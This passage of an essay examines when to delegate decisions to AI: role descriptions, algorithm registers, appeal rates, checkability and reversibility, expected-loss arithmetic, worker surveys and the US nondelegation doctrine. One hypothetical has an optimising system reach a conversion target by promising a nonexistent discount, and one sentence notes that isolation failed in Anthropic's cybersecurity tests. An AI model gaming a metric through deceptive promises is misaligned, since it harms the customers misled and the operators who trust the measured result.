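Some governments have published role descriptions voluntarily. In 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki opened algorithm registers, with a page describing each system's purpose, data and human oversight. The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed them. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that the registers covered only a few systems and risked becoming "ethics theater", which makes the use of AI in welfare look normal without addressing whether a city should use it there at all.

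National registers have been incomplete. The UK made transparency records mandatory for central government departments in early 2024. A year later, only 33 records had appeared, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025). In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit found that 5 percent of the 433 AI systems it identified in central government were in the national register. Registration was not yet legally required there, and some of the systems were still experiments. Both countries' registers have grown since.

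An incomplete register can mislead the people who consult it. Suppose a claimant thinks there is an even chance that software helped to decide her claim. She searches the register and finds nothing. If the register lists 5 percent of systems, the chance that software was involved is still

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 0.49

so her search has told her almost nothing. With 95 percent coverage, the chance would fall to about 5 percent. A government that publishes a few dozen entries should state next to the search box how many systems are missing.

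These figures measure what governments published, not whether anyone used an entry to challenge a decision. A claimant who receives a denial letter is unlikely to search for a database, so the organisation could print the entry in the letter.

### Feeling fairly treated and winning an appeal

Most experiments on contesting AI decisions measure how fair people find the process. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios compared several ways of appealing a content moderation decision with having no appeal. None of the forms of appeal made the decision seem fairer or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control.

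Participants' written appeals were more revealing than their ratings. People disputed the platform's aims, its inconsistency, and its use of automation, as well as the decision itself. A role description could supply material for such complaints, but an appeals team that can only restore or remove a post cannot address them.

Mireia Yurrita and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). They showed 267 people a loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a chance to contest it. Explanations made people think they had been better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. They found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. If that holds more widely, telling claimants that "a caseworker decides each one" may reassure them less than offices hope.

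An office cannot learn from either study whether a description helps people overturn wrong decisions. Someone may feel fairly treated and accept a denial that she could have reversed. The number of appeals is also ambiguous, because it may fall when decisions improve or when people give up.

American health insurers have to give patients the reason for a denial and tell them how to appeal. In *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025), the health policy organisation KFF found that patients on the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims. Insurers upheld 56 percent of the denials that were appealed and overturned the rest. These figures cover all denials, not only those that involve software, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Still, the figures suggest that a notice with reasons and appeal instructions is not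 enough to get most wrong decisions corrected.

No experiment seems to have varied the description of an AI's role and counted the appeals that people make and win. A benefits office could run one by adding the description to a random half of its denial letters, without changing the reasons or deadline given. Caseworkers would also need to review a sample of the denials blind to check whether they were correct. If the description led mainly to appeals against correct denials, it would add work without correcting many mistakes.

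### Notice without a remedy

A sceptic could fairly conclude that these laws concentrate on what is cheap to provide. An office can print a sentence on every letter for almost nothing, while a proper appeal takes a trained person's time. Few people would spend years in court over €10 a month, as CK did. She had a final Austrian court ruling in her favour in October 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing it declined to do so. She was still in court more than five years later, when the judges in Luxembourg answered questions about her case.

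The usual reply is that people can't use a remedy unless they know there is something to challenge. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge a decision if they can't see why it went against them. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), calls an explanation "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or going to court. Neither publication offers measurements, and van Terheyden's appeal is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim.

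The Dutch government's SyRI system is better evidence that clear descriptions help. It combined records from many agencies to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The law didn't require the authorities to tell people individually that the system had flagged them, so those people had little chance to challenge it. Civil liberties groups that knew about the system went to court instead. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside could check how the system worked. Public knowledge of a system's role can therefore protect people who never hear about it, if someone else has the standing and money to sue.

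The sceptic and the defender describe different factors in the same multiplication. Suppose an office wrongly denies 1,000 claims, and a fifth of the claimants who learn enough to suspect a mistake will appeal. All figures in this example are invented.

| | Neither | Good notice only | Good remedy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants who suspect a mistake | 100 | 600 | 100 | 600 |
| Appeals | 20 | 120 | 20 | 120 |
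| Share of appeals that succeed | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong denials corrected | 1 | 6 | 10 | 60 |

Better notice leads to five more corrected denials if appeals almost never succeed, and 50 more if appeals work. An office should therefore fix a bad appeals process before improving its letters, but improve the letters first if the process is good and few people use it.

Even with both, 940 of the 1,000 wrong denials stand, mostly because people don't suspect a mistake or don't appeal. An office that wants to correct those can't rely on claimants to report them. If there are 5,000 denials in total, caseworkers who properly re-examined 500 chosen at random would find about 100 of the wrong ones, including some from people who would never have appealed.

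## Describability compared with other tests for delegation

An office that has to re-examine hundreds of denials by hand may wonder whether it should have delegated the work at all. It can't decide that from the role description alone. Other tests for delegation are whether someone can check the AI's work, whether they can undo it, how much harm a mistake would do, whether the AI is capable enough, and whether people would rather keep the task.

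Tomašev and colleagues list 11 characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it. The table applies them to the shop's credit role, in which the agent may offer up to £20 "when a complaint seems fair".

| Characteristic | Question for the shop | Does the description answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | What limits apply? | Yes, £20 per offer |
| Resource requirements | What data and tools does the agent need? | Partly |
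| Criticality | How bad is a wrong decision? | Partly, since each offer has a cap |
| Subjectivity | Is success a matter of fact or of taste? | Partly, since "seems fair" signals a judgment |
| Verifiability | How cheaply can someone check an offer? | No |
| Reversibility | Can the shop take a credit back? | No |
| Contextuality | How much private customer history must the agent see? | No |
| Complexity | How many steps and how much reasoning does it take? | No |
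| Uncertainty | How often will the facts be unclear? | No |
| Duration | How long does each case take? | No |
| Cost | What does the agent cost to run? | No |

A task's duration and cost mostly affect whether delegating it is worthwhile, while its verifiability and reversibility affect whether delegating it is safe. People can check a formal mathematical proof without trusting the agent that wrote it, but with open-ended research they have to either trust the agent or check its work laboriously. If an agent drafts an email instead of sending it, there is still time to fix a mistake.

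### Easy to check, cheap to undo

Some software teams use only those two characteristics to decide what to delegate. In *How much can you delegate to agents?*, a newsletter article from the software company PostHog, Yoon (2026) recommends asking whether the agent's work is easy to check and whether its mistakes are easy to undo.

| | Cheap to undo | Costly to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | The agent works alone | The agent does the work, but it takes effect only after a final safety check |
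| **Hard to check** | The agent drafts and a person judges each version | The agent only assists |

When a PostHog engineer had an agent rewrite the program that interprets database queries, he barely read the new code, because he could check its output automatically. But every query at the company passes through that program, so PostHog ran the new version alongside the old one and then switched over in stages. Another engineer had to change an assumption built into all the company's feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a product on or off. No automatic check would have found every place that relied on it, and a mistake would have affected live customers. He did the risky part by hand and had agents copy the new logic into other programming languages.

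The two questions gave the engineers a reason to treat the jobs differently. Describability would not have, because both jobs are easy to describe in a sentence.

The rule is weaker where the goal is easy to measure but the role is vague. Yoon suggests giving hard-to-check work a measurable target, such as having a system rewrite a landing page until 3 percent of visitors convert (for example, by signing up or buying something). Anyone can check the figure and restore the old page. But the system might reach 3 percent by promising a discount that doesn't exist, and restoring the page wouldn't help customers who had already paid. A role description such as "rewords the page but changes no prices or promises" would rule this out.

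Yoon also argues that the right amount of autonomy depends on the task and not on how good the model is. A rough formula suggests that both matter. Suppose an agent makes a mistake with probability p, and someone catches the mistake in time with probability c. Fixing a mistake that someone catches costs u, and one that nobody catches in time costs h. The expected loss per decision is

p × [c × u + (1 − c) × h]

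A more capable agent has a lower p. c is higher when the work is easy to check, u is lower when it is easy to undo, and h is low when the stakes are low. The figures here are invented.

| | Coding agent's change | Shop's £20 credit | Benefit claim in the wrong queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake (p) | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of catching it in time (c) | 60% | 5% | 50% |
| Cost if someone catches it (u) | £20 | £1 | £50 |
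| Cost if nobody does (h) | £500 | £20 | £2,000 |
| Expected loss per decision | £21.20 | £0.95 | £51.25 |

The credit is by far the hardest of the three tasks to check, yet it loses the least because so little is at stake. A model that halved the chance of a mistake would halve every figure in the bottom row, but it would still lose about £26 per benefit claim, more than the current model loses on either of the other tasks.

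Describability does not appear in the formula, but the delegator needs a description before she can estimate h. The formula also doesn't account for who bears the loss, which is the shop itself when it gives bad credits but the claimant when the office makes a mistake.

### What people want to keep

People may also want to keep a task for reasons unrelated to mistakes. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) surveyed Americans about 100 tasks, from cleaning a house to planning cancer treatment. For each task, about five people imagined doing it themselves and another five imagined asking somebody else to do it. Both groups answered questions about the task's difficulty and risk and their trust in an AI to do it, and the first group also rated their motivation. They then chose how much to delegate, from 1 (a person works alone) to 4 (the AI works alone).

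The most common choice was for a person to lead and the AI to help. None of the 100 tasks had an average that favoured full automation. Trust in the AI's ability correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, at 0.52 for people's own tasks and 0.59 for tasks they would give to others. People were less willing to delegate tasks that required social skills or creativity. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Lubars and Tan found no significant correlation with risk or motivation. Whether people thought they would need the AI to explain its actions also had no detectable relationship with their willingness to delegate.

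That last result isn't strong evidence against describability, because the question was about the AI's reasons, not its role. The survey is also from before modern chatbots, and five answers are too few to conclude much about any one task. Its examples are still useful. People gave reading bedtime stories to their child an average of 1.8 and scheduling an important business meeting a 3, although they considered the meeting riskier. A parent can describe bedtime reading well and check it by listening, and a bad reading would do no lasting harm, but the parent may still want to do it themselves.

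Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers about 844 tasks that they do on computers in their jobs, and had 52 AI experts judge how well AI could do the same tasks. For 46.1 percent of the tasks, workers on average wanted automation, most often to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the figure was only 17.1 percent. Workers' desire for automation was only weakly related to the experts' ratings of AI's ability (a rank correlation of 0.17, where 1 would mean that both groups put the tasks in the same order). For 47.5 percent of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary.

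Shao and colleagues use the term "red light" zone for tasks that AI can do but workers don't want automated. They collected their data in early 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. If workers' wishes have changed more slowly, this zone has probably grown.

These wishes should not decide the matter alone, because the survey did not ask the people whom the work affects. A caseworker may enjoy sorting claims while claimants would much prefer a faster service. But if a delegator ignores her staff, the reviewers may resent the tool or not understand it. When workers described how they would like to use AI, the most common answer, from 23.1 percent, was an AI with a specific role, so some workers already think in terms close to a role description. One wanted an agent to check quality reports on genetic sequencing data and flag samples that might have problems.

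### A clear description of a bad delegation

The description "Decides alone which prisoners to release; the justice minister answers for its decisions" answers all four questions and could be completely true. A government that relied only on the describability test would have to approve this delegation.

The other tests give strong reasons to refuse. The ministry could count the crimes committed by people the software released, but it would never learn what the people kept in prison would have done, so many of the software's mistakes would go undetected. Nobody could undo the mistakes either, whether they led to a violent crime or to two unnecessary years in prison.

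People also disagree about whether better predictions would settle the matter. If the software predicted reoffending more accurately than parole boards do, someone who cares only about results could argue that keeping the boards in charge leads to avoidable deaths and keeps harmless people locked up. That is a serious argument for showing a board the predictions, but a weaker one for abolishing the board, because a prisoner may be owed a hearing before someone who can listen, change their mind and give reasons. The public may also want the power to imprison to stay with people it can remove. These are questions about legitimacy, which depends on whether the delegator has the right to hand over the decision and whether the people subject to it have had a fair say.

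The closest data in Lubars and Tan suggest that many people would object. Judging a defendant's risk of reoffending averaged 1.8 out of 4 and serving on a jury averaged 1.4, among the lowest scores in the survey. The clear sentence at least makes it easier to object. Fewer people would have known what they were being asked to accept if the ministry had announced "a modern, data-driven release process".

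### Harmless work that is hard to describe

The test can also reject work that is fine to delegate. A novelist who wants to talk through her plot with a chatbot doesn't know beforehand whether it will suggest a twist, question a character's motives or recommend cutting a chapter. Her best description of the task may be "helps me think", which is as vague as "looks after our customers". The chatbot's help is also hard to check, since no one can prove that a plot idea is good. But the task is still fine to delegate, because the chatbot can't change her manuscript and she can ignore any idea she dislikes.

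She can pass the test by describing the limits instead of the content, with a sentence such as "Talks over ideas with me and changes nothing; I decide what to use". Readers would almost always agree on whether that sentence allows a given action. This also works for an agent that experiments freely on an isolated copy of a website. The less an AI can change, the less precise the description of its work needs to be. But the delegator then depends on the isolation being real, which it wasn't in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

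Brainstorming is not always harmless, either. The novelist might paste in a friend's private letters, a kind of risk that Tomašev and colleagues cover under contextuality. A manager who takes all her plans from a chatbot has given it real authority, even though it can't change anything itself.

A novelist who isn't allowed to brainstorm with AI loses some ideas, but people could lose years of freedom if the prison software is approved. A vague description is therefore a good reason to stop and look more closely at a task, but the decision to delegate it requires more than a clear description.

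### Ninety-eight years of intelligible principles

American courts have applied a similar test to human delegates since 1928. The US Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, which can't settle every detail and leaves many to government agencies. In *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States*, the Supreme Court allowed this as long as Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Later judges explained that Congress must state the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority clearly enough for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has obeyed. A role description should similarly let an overseer or a claimant tell whether the AI has followed it.

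Only two laws have failed the test, both in 1935, according to the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). One let the President ban shipments of petroleum products without any policy on when or why. The other let him approve codes of conduct for industries across the country, with little guidance beyond general aims such as expanding the economy. But the Court has upheld laws that required agencies to regulate in the "public interest" or to set "just and reasonable" rates. A *Harvard Law Review* note on the case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the doctrine "remarkably lax".

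The 2025 case was about a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for poor and rural households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecommunications companies pay into the fund, and set their payments for early 2022 at 25.2 percent of their projected revenue. The law sets no numerical maximum and requires only that the money be "sufficient". An appeals court described the law's limits as "contentless" and "amorphous", but the Supreme Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, since a friend asked to order sufficient food for five people hasn't done so if he orders 500 pizzas. Other parts of the law explain what the money must be sufficient for. They require, for example, that the services be essential, affordable and already common in people's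 homes.

The challengers wanted the law to contain a number. The Supreme Court replied that a limit of $5 trillion would then be acceptable, although it would restrain nobody. A numerical limit on an AI agent can be useless for the same reason. The shop's £20 cap works because fair credits are about that size, whereas a £1 million cap would be just as precise but wouldn't restrain the agent.

Later rulings have not made the test stricter. In June 2026 the Court declined to hear a challenge to an environmental rule on refrigerant chemicals (Clark, 2026, *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*). The Court gave no reasons, so its order is not an endorsement of the rule. That September, the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) still described the Court's approach as flexible.

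The Supreme Court did limit the President's power in another way in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which concerned tariffs he had imposed under an emergency law allowing him to "regulate" imports. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) explains that six of the nine justices held that this wording does not authorise tariffs. They didn't strike the law down. Three of the six also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the government to have clear permission from Congress for powers of great economic or political importance. However, the law firm Dorsey & Whitney notes that this part of the opinion sets no precedent.

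### What the courts' experience suggests

A test of clarity can become very easy to pass when the people applying it have reasons to avoid failing anything. Judges who read "intelligible" strictly might have to strike down dozens of laws that the country relies on. A manager who has already paid for an AI customer agent has a similar reason to decide that "looks after our customers" is a clear enough description of its task.

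Nobody has found an obvious place to draw the line, either. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, suggests that the old test may survive partly because it has no workable replacement, but more likely because the Court now limits agencies through other doctrines. Delegators have one advantage, which is that they can ask several readers to sort a list of actions and measure how much the readers agree.

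The Supreme Court also expects more guidance from Congress when an agency's decisions could affect the whole economy than when they concern a narrow technical question. This is worth copying when delegating to AI, since a loose task description may be good enough for brainstorming but not for decisions about benefits. The tariff ruling suggests treating an important power as withheld unless the description clearly grants it. OpenAI's Model Spec takes a similar approach to serious side effects.

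Laws have failed the test only twice in 98 years, but this may be because Congress writes clearer laws knowing that a court could reject vague ones. A low override rate is ambiguous in the same way. Courts have upheld the vague phrase "public interest", which makes this explanation less convincing, but they read the phrase in the context of a long statute that gives it a more definite meaning. Agencies also answer to judges, legislators and the press. An AI agent with a vague one-line role may have no comparable context or oversight.

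Courts are also in a much more awkward position than delegators, because they have to decide whether to overturn the work of an elected legislature, often years afterwards. The shop can rewrite its sentence in five minutes, so it has less excuse for being lenient. Courts ask whether Congress gave enough guidance, while the describability test also requires the description to be true.

A related doctrine covers delegation to private parties and comes closer to testing legitimacy. In 1936 the Supreme Court rejected a law that let the largest coal producers negotiate wages and hours with mine workers and bind smaller competitors to the result. That arrangement is easy to describe, but the Court objected that the producers' interests were opposed to those of the firms they would regulate. Four years later it accepted a revised version in which producers only proposed prices and other rules, and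 a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

But the legal standard for an official's approval is low. In the 2025 case, a private company prepared the forecasts behind the FCC's charges, and challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court considered it enough that the company's recommendations needed the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". The Polish clerks who rejected fewer than one computer result in 100 would also have counted as being in charge under that standard.

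Judges reading the same law sometimes disagree about who is in charge. A private authority polices doping in American horse racing and can investigate and fine people, subject to later review by a federal agency. One appeals court concluded that the private authority runs enforcement, and another that it is subordinate to the agency. Requests for the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement were pending in September 2026.

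### An ordered procedure

A delegator can combine the tests by asking the questions in this order:

1. **Can someone describe the role?** If not, she should split or redesign the task, or confine the AI to a place where it can't change anything important.
2. **Is the description true?** She should list what the AI can access and, where people make the final decision, use a blind review to measure its influence.
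3. **Who will check the work?** She should work out how many results they can check properly, and run a trial to see how often the AI is right.
4. **What would it cost to undo a mistake?** She should count the cost at the time when somebody would probably notice it.
5. **How much is at stake?** She should consider the worst single mistake, a small mistake repeated all week, and who would pay for each.
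6. **Is the delegation legitimate?** She should ask whether she has the right to hand over the decision, and find out what her staff and the people affected think.

The description comes first because the other answers depend on it. Legitimacy comes last because people can't fairly accept or reject an arrangement until someone has described it to them truthfully. But a delegator who can already see that the answer on legitimacy is no, as with the prison software, can skip the other questions. For short, harmless tasks, the whole procedure would take longer than the work.

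| | Benefits tool | Coding agent | Customer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Passes | Passes once it names the reviewer | Fails, so the shop narrows it to delivery questions and £20 credits |
| Truth | Unknown until the office tests whether caseworkers really decide | True if the agent has no keys to live systems | True if the payment system blocks larger credits |
| Checking | Hard, since the right queue may be clear only after a full assessment | Fairly easy with tests and a reviewer, who will still miss some defects | Easy for dates, hard for fairness |
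| Undoing | Moving a claim is easy, but nobody can give back the weeks of waiting | Easy before the reviewer accepts the change, usually possible later | Easy for a wrong date, awkward for a credit |
| Stakes | Claimants' rent and food | Depends on what the program does | Up to £8,000 a week if the agent makes 400 offers |
| Legitimacy | Needs a legal basis and a working appeal | Rarely a problem | Rarely a problem, since the shop is spending its own money |

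Describability changes the answer most for the customer agent. The shop can't say whether "looks after our customers" is easy to check or undo, because some parts of the job are and others aren't. Once the shop has narrowed the role, the stakes matter more than the description, so it might add a weekly limit of £1,000 to the £20 cap.

The decision to delegate to the coding agent depends mostly on whether its work can be checked and undone. A team using Yoon's two questions would reach nearly the same decision without writing a role description. Writing one would still prompt the team to name the reviewer and look at the agent's keys.

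The benefits tool easily passes the first step, but an office that stopped there would miss the main problem. The tool's mistakes are hard to spot, and a claimant who waits four extra months may lose her home before anyone finds the error. The office could reduce the harm by guaranteeing that the tool will delay no claim by more than ten days, and adding this guarantee to the description. If it has too few caseworkers to keep that promise, it should process claims in the order they arrive.
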